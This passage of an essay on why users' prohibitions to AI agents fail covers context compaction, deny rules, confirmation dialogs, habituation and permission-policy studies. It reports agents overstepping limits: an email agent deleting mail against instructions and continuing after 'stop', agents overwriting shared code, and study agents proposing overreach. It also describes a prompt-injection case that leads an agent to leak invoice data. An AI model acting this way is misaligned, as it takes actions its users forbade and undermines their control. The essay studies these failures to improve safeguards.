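A summary can do damage without dropping a rule entirely. "The user wants suggestions for clearing out old mail" is a fair description of Yue's request, but it no longer forbids anything. "The user wants old mail cleared out" is worse because it omits that Yue asked only for suggestions. The program also summarises the start of a conversation first, including any instructions given there. Because the model writes the summary to continue a job, it may well describe the job more fully than the restrictions on it.

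Some invented numbers show why the size of the inbox matters. Suppose the window holds 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and each email takes up 300. A test inbox of 50 messages uses 15,000 tokens, and the rule stays exactly as the user typed it. A real inbox of 5,000 messages uses 1.5 million, so the program has to compact the conversation about seven times. If the rule survives each compaction with probability 0.95, it survives all seven with probability 0.95⁷, or about 70%. (A trial on the small inbox would never have revealed the problem.)

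Yue's explanation is plausible, but the public evidence does not prove it. According to Gizmodo's *Meta Exec Learns the Hard Way*, the agent later wrote that it remembered the instruction and had "violated" it. If that were true, compaction would not be the cause. But a model's account of its past behaviour is poor evidence, because the model generates it from whatever text is in its context at the time. By then this included several angry messages from Yue, from which the agent could easily have inferred that it had broken a rule. The original compaction summary would settle the question. Accounts of the damage also differ. Gizmodo reported that the agent deleted the entire inbox, but one command in the screenshot trashed only messages that were older than 15 February and not on a list to keep.

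Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent kept going after it was told to stop, since those messages were the newest in the conversation. The program may have held them back until the current run of commands had finished. A user can easily assume that typing "stop" shuts the agent down immediately, but here it only sent another message, and the control for shutting the agent down was on a computer in another room.

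#### What the case can show about lay users

Yue is not a lay user, and she called her error a "rookie mistake", but her case shows that a clearly worded instruction can fail. Her instruction was better than the example rule because it didn't depend on a word like "important" and it specified exactly what would end the restriction. The agent had also followed the same sort of instruction on the test inbox, so the instruction probably didn't fail because the agent misunderstood it.

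Lay users are certainly less likely than an expert to know that compaction exists, though it doesn't follow that they make this mistake far more often. Neither of the opposite misconceptions Lin describes, that language models remember everything and that they remember nothing, accounts for compaction, after which an agent remembers some things and loses others without telling the user which. A lay user would probably also have taken longer to realise what was happening and to find a way to stop it.

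But experts take risks that other people don't. Yue installed an agent that could run commands on her computer and connected it to her real mailbox. Many lay users would instead use a commercial product that might ask before deleting anything. One incident cannot show how often agents lose instructions, and this one became news partly because of Yue's job. Someone without followers who had never heard of compaction might think they had pressed the wrong button.

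### How long stated prohibitions last

Most of the test results in the preceding sections concern single replies, so they are a poor basis for estimating how an agent will behave after six hours of work. For example, the requirements that GPT-4o missed in Yang and colleagues' longest prompts were still in its context when it answered. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* comes closer to testing long work. It found that models' performance fell by 39% on average when they received a request in pieces over several turns instead of all at once. But it tested how well models completed tasks rather than whether they obeyed prohibitions, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

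An agent that almost always obeys a rule in single decisions can still be likely to break it during a long task. If the agent obeys the rule with probability q each time it applies, and the occasions are independent, the probability that it never breaks the rule in n occasions is qⁿ. For q = 0.999 and n = 1,000, this is about 37%.

But the occasions usually aren't independent. An agent that has lost a rule will break it repeatedly, as Yue's did, while one that still has the rule may never break it. An average of 99% compliance could mean that a hundred users each lose one message in a hundred, or that 99 users lose nothing and one loses everything. The second pattern is harder to guard against because almost every user has an excellent experience with the agent. A test of long tasks should therefore report how many tasks ended without any breach and whether breaches became more common after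 the first compaction, since an average over all decisions would show neither.

### Sentences, files and enforced limits

Yue could have forbidden deletion in the software instead of in the conversation. The documentation for Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, shows most clearly how much difference this makes, because it explains what happens to a prohibition in each place a user might put one. However, lay users are not the main audience, and documentation describes how a product should behave, not how well it does.

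In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model called the classifier reviews many of the agent's actions before they run. If the user types "don't push" (don't upload the code) or "wait until I review before deploying", the classifier treats this as a reason to block matching actions. The restriction lasts until the user lifts it, even if the agent judges that a condition has been met. This is close to what a trusting user would expect, but Claude Code doesn't store the restriction as a rule. The classifier finds it by rereading the conversation at every check, so the restriction can disappear if compaction has removed the message. Anthropic tells users who want a "hard guarantee" to add a deny rule.

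Users can also put standing instructions in a CLAUDE.md file, which the classifier sees too. The program can reload this file after compaction, so it is a better place than the chat for a rule that has to last for months. The models still have to interpret the rule, and they might apply "important" too narrowly or treat today's request to empty a folder as overriding it.

Ordinary program code enforces a deny rule by blocking any action that matches it, in every mode, including one that skips nearly all other checks. An ask rule works similarly, but the program prompts the user instead of blocking the action outright. Compaction doesn't affect these rules because they aren't part of the conversation.

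| | Sentence in the chat | Saved instruction file | Deny or ask rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| What applies it | A model | A model | Program code |
| Does it survive compaction? | Only if the summary keeps it | Yes, if the program reloads the file | Yes |
| Can it use the word "important"? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Likely failure | The agent loses it | The agent misreads it | It doesn't match the action |

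Enforced limits can also fail, because they are literal. Anthropic's rules match a command as the agent writes it, but an agent can often get the same result with a different command. For example, a rule against the command for deleting files may not stop the agent from overwriting a file with an empty one. The user faces the same problem of literal interpretation as Pane and Myers's participants, and has to think of every form that a deletion could take.

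Program code also can't tell which messages are important. To enforce the example rule in code, the user would have to replace it with a rule such as "ask before every send and every delete", which produces the forty questions about newsletters, or with a list of protected folders, which misses the sixth folder. A reasonable compromise is to enforce a crude limit on the worst outcomes and leave the finer judgement to the agent. For example, the email connection could let the agent move messages to the trash but not empty it, and write drafts but not send them. The agent could then misread "important", or lose the rule, without doing anything permanent.

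Many users never choose between instructing an agent and restricting what it can do, because they don't know there is more than one option. A chat box accepts "Never delete anything" like any other message, with no indication that the prohibition is only a request. In an ordinary program, users usually forbid something by changing a setting, which the program then enforces. Users who expect the same of a chat box will believe the agent can no longer delete anything, although they have only given it an instruction to read.

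Even real settings can mislead people who go by their names. Claude Code has a mode called "acceptEdits", which lets the agent delete files in the user's working folder without asking, as well as edit them. Another mode, "dontAsk", makes the program refuse any action it would otherwise have asked about, though a lay user could easily take the name to mean "go ahead without asking me". Misreading "acceptEdits" is more serious because the user could lose files, whereas misreading "dontAsk" only leaves the agent doing less than the user wanted.

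The designers of auto mode built in some of the caution that Yarosh and Zave's participants expected of a door lock. A user can block an action with a general prohibition but must be more specific to unblock one. Telling the agent "you can force-push" (overwrite the shared copy of the code) has no effect unless the user also specifies what it may overwrite. By default, the classifier also blocks the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session began, so a user whose rule was lost to compaction may still have some protection. Yue's agent was a different product, and a safeguard like this might not have stopped it from moving messages to the trash, since the owner can usually recover them from there. Anthropic warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety".

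### Limits that exist only in the user's mind

A user can also trust a limit that nobody has set, for example by believing that a coding agent can't read the files listed in .gitignore. Sanchez and colleagues give this as an illustration, without figures for how many people believe it.

A .gitignore file tells the version-control program Git which files to leave out of its records. It is an instruction to Git, and an AI agent is a different program. Still, it is sensible to guess that the list also keeps an agent away from those files, since Git does leave them out, the file's name contains the word "ignore", and the listed files are often ones their owner wants to keep private. By default, Claude Code's auto mode allows the agent to read a file called .env, where programmers commonly keep passwords and access keys, and to send those keys to the services they belong to. The work often requires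 this, but someone relying on .gitignore would think it impossible.

This over-trust differs from Yue's, because she had given an instruction and could reasonably expect the agent to follow it. The user who relies on .gitignore has never told the agent anything about the private files, because the user assumes the agent can't reach them. Without an instruction, neither better wording nor a model that follows instructions perfectly can help. The user needs a deny rule for those files or, better still, a sandbox, which restricts what the agent's commands can reach once they run. Keeping the passwords on another computer would also work, and doesn't depend on understanding the agent.

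Similarly, someone may assume that an email agent can't see messages in a folder marked "Private", or that it can't send from their work address because they only mention their personal one. The folder's label helps its owner find things, but the agent can still read the messages unless the mail service restricts its access.

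## Why misunderstandings go unnoticed

A user can distrust an agent and still miss its mistakes. Suppose someone who worries about the rule "Never delete or send anything important without asking me" looks through the inbox every evening. The inbox contains only the messages the agent kept, and few people would notice that one email out of several hundred is gone. Wariness makes over-trust less likely, because over-trust is a misjudgement of the risk, but it helps a user notice mistakes only if it leads them to look where the evidence is, such as the trash folder. Unnoticed mistakes can also cause over-trust, because a user who notices no errors will reasonably conclude that errors are rare.

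### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent misreads the example rule in one message out of 200, and the errors are independent. The chance that n messages contain no error is (1 − 1/200)ⁿ, which is about 78% for 50 messages and 8% for 500. So a user who supervises the first 50 messages and then stops will usually have seen no mistakes.

The same reasoning gives a limit on what a clean record can prove. After n messages without an error, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is the rate p at which such a long clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

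(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p ≈ 3/n. The bound is about 6% after 50 clean messages, and lowering it to 0.5% takes 600.

For most users, the bound is higher. If one message in 20 is important, 500 messages give the agent only 25 chances to wrongly skip a question, so the bound on its error rate for important messages is 3/25, or 12%. The calculation also assumes that the user would notice every error. If they would notice only a fraction d of the errors in n messages, the bound rises from 3/n to 3/(nd). For a user who would notice one wrong deletion in four, 500 messages with no noticed errors give a bound of 2.4% instead of 0.6%.

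Even many trials won't reveal a misunderstanding if the relevant case never comes up. An agent that treats solicitors' letters as routine mail will make no mistakes with them until a solicitor writes. Yue's weeks of trouble-free trials on a small inbox had the same limitation. Users can improve on this by choosing the test cases. For example, they can copy an old lease, a bill and a friend's letter into a test folder and tell the agent to clear it out. But people can only choose cases they think of, and those are probably the ones they had in mind when they worded the rule.

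### Missing nonsense in a conversation

People can miss a breakdown in communication even when the evidence is on the screen in front of them. For *Do We Notice when Communication Goes Awry?*, Galantucci and Roberts (2014) had 20 students chat in pairs by instant message for 15 minutes. Each pair looked for colour differences between two copies of a cartoon of five famous people, unaware that another pair was discussing a cartoon of five different people. Four times, for 30 seconds each, the software connected each student to someone from the other pair while still labelling every incoming message "Partner". Afterwards, the researchers told the students that this happened to half of all participants and offered them $3 for correctly guessing whether it had happened to them.

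Of the 19 students with usable answers, 8 (42%) thought that their conversation had been normal. In a second experiment, pairs discussed which famous person they would like to spend a day with, and 5 of 15 missed the crossings. When the researchers excluded conversations in which the crossings might not have been obvious, the shares fell to 33% and 27%. These shares are still far higher than people expect, since all 20 students and professors in a separate survey thought that the person on the receiving end would notice.

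Some of the students who answered correctly were probably guessing. In control sessions without crossings, 6 of 20 students said that someone else's messages had reached them. Before exclusions, 26 of the 40 students with crossed conversations said the same. If 30% of people would say so regardless, only about half of the 40 really noticed, and the other 6 who said so came from the 20 who didn't.

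In a more controlled follow-up, *(In)sensitivity to incoherence in human communication*, Roberts, Langstein and Galantucci (2016) replaced one message that each student received with a planted one. It either referred to a famous person who wasn't in the picture or implied that the partner, whom the student had just met, was of the opposite sex. Of 68 students with reliable answers, 26 missed it. Even after the researchers told everyone that a message had been planted and showed them the transcript, 25 of 79 couldn't find it to within three lines. The same team reports a spoken version in *Surprising blindness to conversational incoherence in both instant messaging and face-to-face speech* (2016). An accomplice said "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" in the middle of a chat, and 20 of 30 people said afterwards that they had heard no nonsensical sentence. Their average confidence was 8.8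 out of 10.

The researchers think people miss misunderstandings partly because conversation serves social purposes, and questioning an odd remark can spoil a pleasant chat. As Grice described, listeners also assume that a remark is relevant and look for a meaning that fits.

It's uncertain how much of this applies to written rules. The students had little at stake, while users care about their own mail and have less reason to be polite to software. Attention also makes a large difference, as four judges who knew what to look for misclassified only 5 of the 40 crossed transcripts. But users normally don't know there is anything to look for, and a misread rule rarely produces nonsense. An agent that deletes a friend's new address might report "Cleared 40 routine messages", which is perfectly coherent. The experiments are good evidence that people smooth over oddities without realising it,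 but they don't estimate how often users miss a misread rule.

### Judging an agent by its results

Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 people use an AI agent for the first time, although most of them used chatbots often. Each person did two tasks, such as planning a holiday or making slides, with Operator or Manus, commercial agents that can control a web browser. The interfaces gave few clear cues about what the agents could do, so participants formed their mental models from what the agents produced. One person expected to have to supply the material for some slides and was delighted when the agent did the research itself.

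Users learn from results reasonably well when they ask for slides, which they can look at, but badly when they prohibit something. A user whose agent has written excellent replies for a month may still have learned nothing about what it will delete.

The participants also missed failures that happened while they were watching. Fourteen of the 31 encountered at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a suspected bot. Operator usually froze without an error message, and many users didn't notice anything was wrong, even though the interviewer periodically asked them what they thought was happening. One said, "I didn't realize it was failing." A user whose agent deletes a message in the background is much less likely to notice.

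A more detailed log doesn't necessarily help users notice misunderstandings. Manus displayed a detailed log of its actions, but Shome and colleagues found that participants struggled with logs in which important steps looked the same as trivial ones. In an email agent's log, for example, the line recording that it had trashed a lease could easily be lost among two hundred lines about newsletters. Satisfaction ratings can't replace checking what the agent did, either. Average usability scores ranged from about 70 to 91 out of 100, depending on the agent and the task, and participants were charitable even when a task failed.

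The study used simple tasks, the products have changed since, and no participant set a safety rule. Newer agents may report failures more clearly, but an agent that misreads a rule has no failure to report, because by its own interpretation it did what the user asked.

### Knowing about errors and still accepting them

*From Use to Oversight* tested whether people who understand how a system works catch more of its errors. One of its two groups of 24 watched a four-minute video about how to use a writing assistant. The other watched a nine-minute video that also explained how the assistant generates suggestions. Everyone then had 20 minutes to write a cover letter with the assistant, which was set to put a spelling or grammar mistake into two of every five suggestions.

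The group with the fuller explanation did worse. They accepted about 11 flawed suggestions per 1,000 words, against 6 in the other group, and an automatic checker found more mistakes in their finished letters. They also tended to find the assistant easier to use. The researchers suggest, as one possible interpretation, that the explanation led to over-trust. Another is that these participants paid more attention to the content of the suggestions than to the spelling.

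The evidence that explanations do harm is weak. An eight-person pilot had the opposite result. The group with the fuller explanation also had a smaller share of native English speakers (42% against 67%), and once the researchers adjusted for native language, the difference in accepted errors was no longer statistically significant. Still, the study gives reason to doubt that teaching people how an AI system works will by itself make them better at catching its mistakes.

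It also suggests that knowing a system makes errors isn't enough to catch them all. Participants in both groups said they had noticed mistakes in the suggestions. If they had chosen suggestions at random, 40% of those they accepted would have contained a planted mistake. The actual shares were 15% and 23%, so they filtered out many mistakes but accepted a fair number, although some people corrected the text afterwards. A misread rule is harder to catch than a spelling mistake, because spelling mistakes are visible on the page and people agree on what counts as one.

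### Tracing an error back to a rule

A user who notices an error still has to work out which rule caused it and how. Brackenbury and colleagues' study of bug classes only asked people to predict what faulty rules would do. But Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Helping Users Debug Trigger-Action Programs*, observed 30 people who spent a total of 84 hours fixing automations in a simulated smart home.

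Each participant received five faulty sets of rules. In one, a bedroom blind that was supposed to let in more sunlight sometimes opened when it was dark outside. The researchers told participants what the problem was and had them experience it in the simulation, but left them to find the cause. On each of four tasks, at most two of the ten participants who had no help from tools fully fixed the fault. Five of the ten did so on the easiest task, which only required changing the time a light came on.

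Misunderstanding the rules was the most common obstacle. In 21 of the 50 sessions without tools, participants were confused about how the parts of a rule work, often because they mistook an event for a state, and none of these sessions ended in a correct repair. In 14 sessions, they didn't know which devices could help or what those devices did. For example, some thought a motion detector would register a person sitting still. In 9 sessions, they failed to identify which action had gone wrong, even though they had just experienced it.

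Some participants tried to cancel a bad rule by adding an opposite one. To stop the blind from opening at night, they added a rule that closed it at 10 p.m. But the original rule opened the blind whenever the room went dark, so switching off the light at 11 p.m. would open it again.

Two experimental tools let participants give feedback on devices' past behaviour instead of rewriting rules. With one, they marked on a timeline when a device should or shouldn't have acted. The other inferred this from their own corrections, such as closing a blind just after it had opened. Both tools then proposed repairs to the rules for participants to choose from. People with the timeline did significantly better than people without tools on three of the five tasks, and people with the inference tool did so on one.

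The inference tool did badly on faults that nobody saw happen. In two tasks, a garage door or an entrance gate sometimes stayed open, and the resident found out only later. Because the resident hadn't corrected anything at the time, the tool had almost no evidence from which to infer a repair. It offered a correct repair for the gate in none of 10 sessions. For the garage door, it offered one in 5 of 10 sessions, because of unrelated activity in the simulation.

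An email agent that learned from its user's corrections could gradually become less safe while seeming to improve. Users notice unnecessary questions sooner than wrong deletions, so they would often correct the agent for asking too much and rarely for asking too little.

People also remained confused about the rules when they used the tools. In 10 of the 100 sessions with tools, participants rejected every correct repair they were offered. According to the paper's text, people who misunderstood a rule's logic still succeeded in 14 of 23 sessions with the timeline and 12 of 20 with the inference tool. But the paper's tables list those figures under a different obstacle, misreading, and show that people who misunderstood the logic succeeded in 4 of 13 and 1 of 8 sessions, respectively. If the tables are right, the tools helped mainly because fewer people misunderstood the logic, and most of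 those who did still failed.

Reading each rule on its own, however carefully, won't reveal faults that lie in how the rules relate to each other. In *Toward a Better Understanding of End-User Debugging Strategies*, Manfredi, Andrao and colleagues planted contradictory and redundant rules in a set for a classroom device, then gave the set to five maths teachers who had never programmed. Two teachers checked the rules one at a time, found no errors and blamed the number of rules. The other three compared rules with each other and found the contradiction, and one of them also found the redundancy. This was a tiny pilot study, but its results are consistent with larger studies, in which people had difficulty with rules that interact.

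When the researchers asked the five teachers how they would test a set of rules, all of them imagined trying it out in class. That is sensible for a device that reacts whenever a child places a tile on it, but a prohibition that matters once in 200 messages raises the sampling problem again, because the trial may never include a message that tests it.

### Blaming the wrong cause

A user who finds a lease in the trash can see that the agent broke a rule but not why. If they decide it was a glitch, they will restore the lease, perhaps restart the agent, and leave the rule as it is. Shome and colleagues' participants made similar guesses when Operator froze, blaming incompatible websites, their computers' security settings or their own mistakes. These were stalled tasks, not broken rules, so the study can't show how often people excuse a violation, but it does show that they readily settle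 on a cause without evidence.

Users may mistake a misread rule for a glitch because the violations can look random. If only one message in 200 triggers the misreading, the violation comes after a long run of correct behavior, just as a one-off fault would. But a misreading will tend to recur with similar messages, and the user can test for that.

Suppose the user thinks a glitch is nine times as likely as a misreading, then puts the lease back among some old newsletters and tells the agent to clear them out again. If a misreading would cause the same error 80% of the time and a glitch only 5%, a second deletion reduces the odds in favour of a glitch from 9:1 to about 0.56:1 (9 × 0.05/0.8). A misreading is now more likely, with a probability of 64%. The user should run this test on a copy, in a new conversation that contains the rule but no complaint about the lease, because an agent that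 has just read the complaint will probably spare the lease however it interprets "important".

If the agent asks about the lease this time, the user still can't be sure that the earlier failure was a glitch. The agent may have lost the rule during a long job, and it would then pass any short test. A user who blames the wording will rewrite a sentence that was already clear, when they needed to put the rule somewhere more durable or set an enforced limit.

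Users can also correctly identify the faulty rule but fix too little of it. After losing the lease, someone might add "Never delete leases," but the agent may still treat an insurance policy or a friend's new address as unimportant. Like the rule that closed the blind at ten, this addition deals with the incident and leaves the faulty rule in place. The user will also find it harder to notice the remaining fault, because the agent now correctly handles the one kind of message they have learned to check.

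## Confirmation dialogs

A confirmation dialog lets the user approve or refuse an action before it runs. The rule "Never delete or send anything important without asking me" is a request for such dialogs. They seem like a good way to catch mistakes the user would otherwise miss, because the agent has to stop and show the user what it is about to do.

A confirmation dialog lets the user stop a single bad action, such as deleting a signed lease, but it rarely exposes the misread rule behind the action. If an agent is told to ask before deleting important mail and takes "important" to mean only urgent, it won't ask about the lease. The software could instead ask before every deletion. The user would then see the question about the lease, among forty or so about newsletters, but refusing that deletion wouldn't correct the agent's reading of "important".

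Some bad actions also look harmless in a dialog. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv. Some steps later, the agent asks in a dialog whether to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the file name is unremarkable, so they would have to know what went into the file to see why they should refuse. An email agent could cause the same problem by accident if it pasted a paragraph from a medical letter into "Notes for Tuesday" and then asked whether to send the notes to a colleague.

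### Habituation

A dialog that shows everything the user needs only helps if the user reads it. Users may stop reading closely because of habituation, a weakening response to something that keeps recurring. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) explains that the brain compares each warning with a stored pattern of earlier ones. If they match, people rely on the stored pattern and look less closely, without deciding to stop paying attention.

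The same research group had already used brain scans and mouse tracking to test a "polymorphic" warning, one that keeps changing its appearance. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, found that people habituated to it much less than to ordinary warnings. Vance and colleagues then tracked habituation over a working week. Each day, fifteen people lay in a scanner and rated the severity of 40 computer security warnings, each shown four times. Activity in the visual areas of the brain fell with repetition. Eye tracking showed that people's gaze settled on about nine points per warning on the first day and about seven on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline. Attention fell more slowly for warnings that changed colour, gained a symbol, jiggled or zoomed in.

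People don't normally read warnings in a scanner, so the researchers also ran a field experiment. They set up what looked like an independent Android app store and asked students to install and rank three apps every weekday for three weeks. Before each installation, the store showed a warning listing the permissions the app wanted. The students had to refuse any app that asked to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record from the microphone or sell their browsing data, and they had to pass a quiz on these rules before they began. Among the 102 students analyzed, those whose warnings always looked the same refused 87% of the risky apps at the start and 55% at the end. For those whose warnings kept changing, the share fell from 87% to 76%.

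The students still remembered the prohibitions and cared about them. In a survey afterwards, they rated their concern about the four permissions at 6 out of 7 on average. So a person can know a safety rule, agree with it and still approve an action that breaks it.

Habituation may not be the only cause. Installing a risky app did the students no harm, so some may have concluded that the warnings didn't matter. But neither group was harmed, and refusals were still 21 percentage points higher in the group whose warnings changed, so the warnings' appearance must have mattered too. The students saw only about five warnings a day, while an agent can ask that many questions in a minute. Vance and colleagues cite an experiment by Bravo-Lillo in which showing a dialog more often cut to a third the share of people who immediately noticed a change in its text.

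### Browser warnings that people heeded

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) examined more than 25 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox had shown to people during ordinary browsing. When the browsers warned that a site would install malicious software or steal passwords, people went ahead only 9% to 23% of the time. These results contradicted the belief that users ignore every warning, which many security researchers had by then drawn from laboratory studies.

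Firefox users continued past 33% of SSL warnings, which appear when the browser can't confirm a site's identity, and Chrome users continued past 70%. Part of this gap arises because Firefox remembered a site that the user had accepted, while Chrome warned again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt imagine someone who turns back from one site and visits another nine times. This person continues past one of two warnings in Firefox and nine of ten in Chrome, although the behaviour is the same. The repeated warnings may also have made people pay less attention. In Chrome, 47% of those who continued past the warning decided within 1.5 seconds, while 47% of those who turned back decided within 3.5 seconds.

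The study shows that people can take warnings seriously, but few of the conditions that helped them do so hold for agents. The warnings about malicious sites were almost always right, filled the whole page, and made leaving the easy option. SSL warnings often came from harmless but badly configured servers, so people who had seen several false alarms had some reason to discount the next one. An agent's dialogs are more like the SSL warnings, because most concern harmless steps and refusing holds up a job the user asked for. If one request in 200 is harmful, a user who approves everything without reading makes the right choice 99.5% of the time.

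### A planted dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes an experiment that tested how often people catch a single harmful request. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The classifier that reviews actions in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

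The testers also stopped fewer of the dangerous commands as they went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is the pattern expected from habituation. The drop could partly reflect differences between people, since those who clicked fastest would have reached 50 prompts soonest.

Anthropic reports that in everyday use, users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. The high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are probably safe. The rejection rate for plans suggests that people read them and form opinions about them, but it doesn't measure how well people spot danger, since a user may reject a plan for being clumsy or because they have changed their mind.

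Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results. It published them to explain why auto mode was becoming the default, in a post that also advertises the extra work customers get done with it. The planted commands were the kind the classifier was built to block. The post doesn't include how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Indiscriminate blocking is an unlikely explanation, because in an earlier test, described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees.

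The testers probably did worse than people protecting their own work would, because they were paid to finish a task in a study environment with none of their own files at risk. Akhawe and Felt describe a laboratory study of browser warnings in which more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them to click through. The testers' prompts also contained commands, which are harder to judge than a plain question such as "Delete the signed lease?". A lay user would probably do no better with a command, but might do much better with the plain question. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how many bad deletions an email user would catch. The fall from 17% to 5% is more likely to carry over, because the setting was equally artificial early and late in a session.

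### Letting a model review the actions

Anthropic also reports how the two kinds of reviewer overlapped. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed. The other figures follow from the totals:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If the testers and the classifier had both reviewed every command, they would have stopped 943, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. The testers caught only 6 (5%) of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so they were a weak backup.

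Automated review does less well when the question is what the user agreed to. In Anthropic's earlier test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had been overeager. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, when a user said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), the classifier accepted this as permission to overwrite the shared copy of the code. A reviewer could just as easily take an email user's "Clear out my inbox" as consent to delete the lease. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode on high-stakes systems.

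The example rule would be hard for such a reviewer for another reason. In Anthropic's original design, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the material the agent has read. This keeps hidden instructions in a web page or an email from influencing the classifier, but a classifier of this kind also couldn't read a message to judge whether it was important. It could enforce "Don't delete anything from my landlord" if the command named the sender, but it would have to guess whether something was important from a subject line or a file name.

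### Standing rules that say "allow", "ask" or "never"

Users can answer some confirmation questions in advance by setting standing rules. Ting Yan tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) with 113 lay users who lived in the United States and worked outside the software industry. Each spent about 11 minutes supervising an agent through a simulated day of emails, a trip to the airport and some tidying up afterwards.

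The day contained 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks the participant had given the agent, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond those tasks. The agent offered to call the airport to confirm the flight, add travel insurance for $12, buy a lounge pass for $25, permanently delete an old work timesheet, read bank transactions, read private messages, and post publicly that the user was travelling.

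One group approved or refused every action. For another, a model had reviewed the actions beforehand. It let eight run and referred ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. The last group first set four standing rules, choosing "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Actions outside these categories ran without confirmation.

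| | Approving each action | Automated review | Own standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Questions per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Share of overreach questions answered yes | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less than people who approved each action (95% confidence interval: 8 to 32 points). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Writing rules did not reliably save time either.

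The rules protected so little because most of them left the decision to the participant. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The seven overreach actions came up 245 times in this group. The "never" rules blocked 31 of them, the "allow" rules let 15 through, and the "ask" rules sent 199 back to the participant, who approved 133. Those approvals accounted for most of the 148 overreach actions that ran.

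This applies to the example rule, which is also an "ask" rule. Of the 35 participants who wrote rules, 29 chose "ask" for deletions. When the agent then asked them about permanently deleting the old timesheet, which nobody had told it to touch, 17 of the 29 agreed.

Participants in all three groups felt similarly in control. This feeling was accurate in that the agent did ask them, but it did not show how much overreach they had stopped. Yan's question about control measured only the participants' impression. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of programmers working with agents, distinguishes how carefully people think they have checked an agent's work from what they actually do to check it, and from whether they find and fix the defect that the researchers planted.

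Software developers tend to choose "allow" when they write standing rules. Anthropic reports that by June 2026 about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some kinds of command without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to let almost anything through. Timing may explain the difference from Yan's participants, who chose their rules before the agent had done anything, and so before any prompts had interrupted them. A developer is more likely to write a rule after many interruptions. If so, a lay user's "ask" may turn into "allow" within a few weeks, but Yan's study simulated a single day, which was too short to show this.

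A firm "never" can stop useful actions, and participants' "never" rules blocked 11 necessary ones in all. The exception was private information, where "never" would have been the ideal choice in this study because it would have blocked both attempts to read private data and nothing necessary. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose it there, but they couldn't have known in advance what would happen that day.

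Software also has to recognise which actions a rule covers. In a separate test, Yan had a language model sort tools into categories by their names and descriptions, then simulated "never" rules for each type of action. The rules failed to block 14% of the tools they should have blocked and blocked 4% of the tools they should have allowed.

### Why people approved overreach

These approvals may not all be failures of protection, because users clearly welcomed some of the extra actions. When the agent asked people about calling the airport, between 84% and 100% agreed, and a human assistant who offered to make that call would seem thoughtful. Yan defined overreach by what the task required, not by what participants might be glad to have.

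That helps to explain why every group approved so much, but not why the group with standing rules approved the most. Excluding the airport call, people asked to approve each action still approved 32% of the overreach, those with automated review 40% and those with their own rules 61%. Some approvals also contradicted answers that participants had given about similar situations before the simulated day. In the group with standing rules, "ask" rules sent back 56 overreach actions that participants had said they would never want, and participants approved 24 of them. They may have reconsidered once they saw the details, or given in because the request looked reasonable and the button was there.

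Habituation is a poor explanation for why people with standing rules blocked less overreach than those who approved every action. People with standing rules answered fewer questions, about 11 each compared with 18. A session of 11 minutes may also be too short for habituation to matter much.

Selection explains part of the difference in approval rates. The strictest participants had used "never", so their software blocked those actions without asking, and the "ask" questions went to a more permissive group. But selection can't explain the difference in the totals, which include everyone. In the group with standing rules, 60% of all overreach actions ran, compared with 40% among people who decided on each action. If people with "ask" rules had approved at the same 40% rate, the group with standing rules would have blocked about 61% of the overreach, slightly more than the other group.

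Perhaps people who have written rules feel they have already taken care of safety, and treat each question the AI still asks as a formality. Or "ask me first" may have led them to see themselves as granting requests, while people who approved every action saw themselves as inspectors. The study can't distinguish these explanations, because the three conditions differed in several ways.

The result could also reflect chance or how participants were recruited. The study has a single author and small groups. Yan assigned people to conditions at random at first, but later recruited more people only for the group with standing rules. Among the 94 participants from the random phase, standing rules similarly blocked 25 points less overreach than approving each action did, but only 16 of those participants had written rules. The money, messages and timesheets were not real, and people might refuse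 more often if they were.

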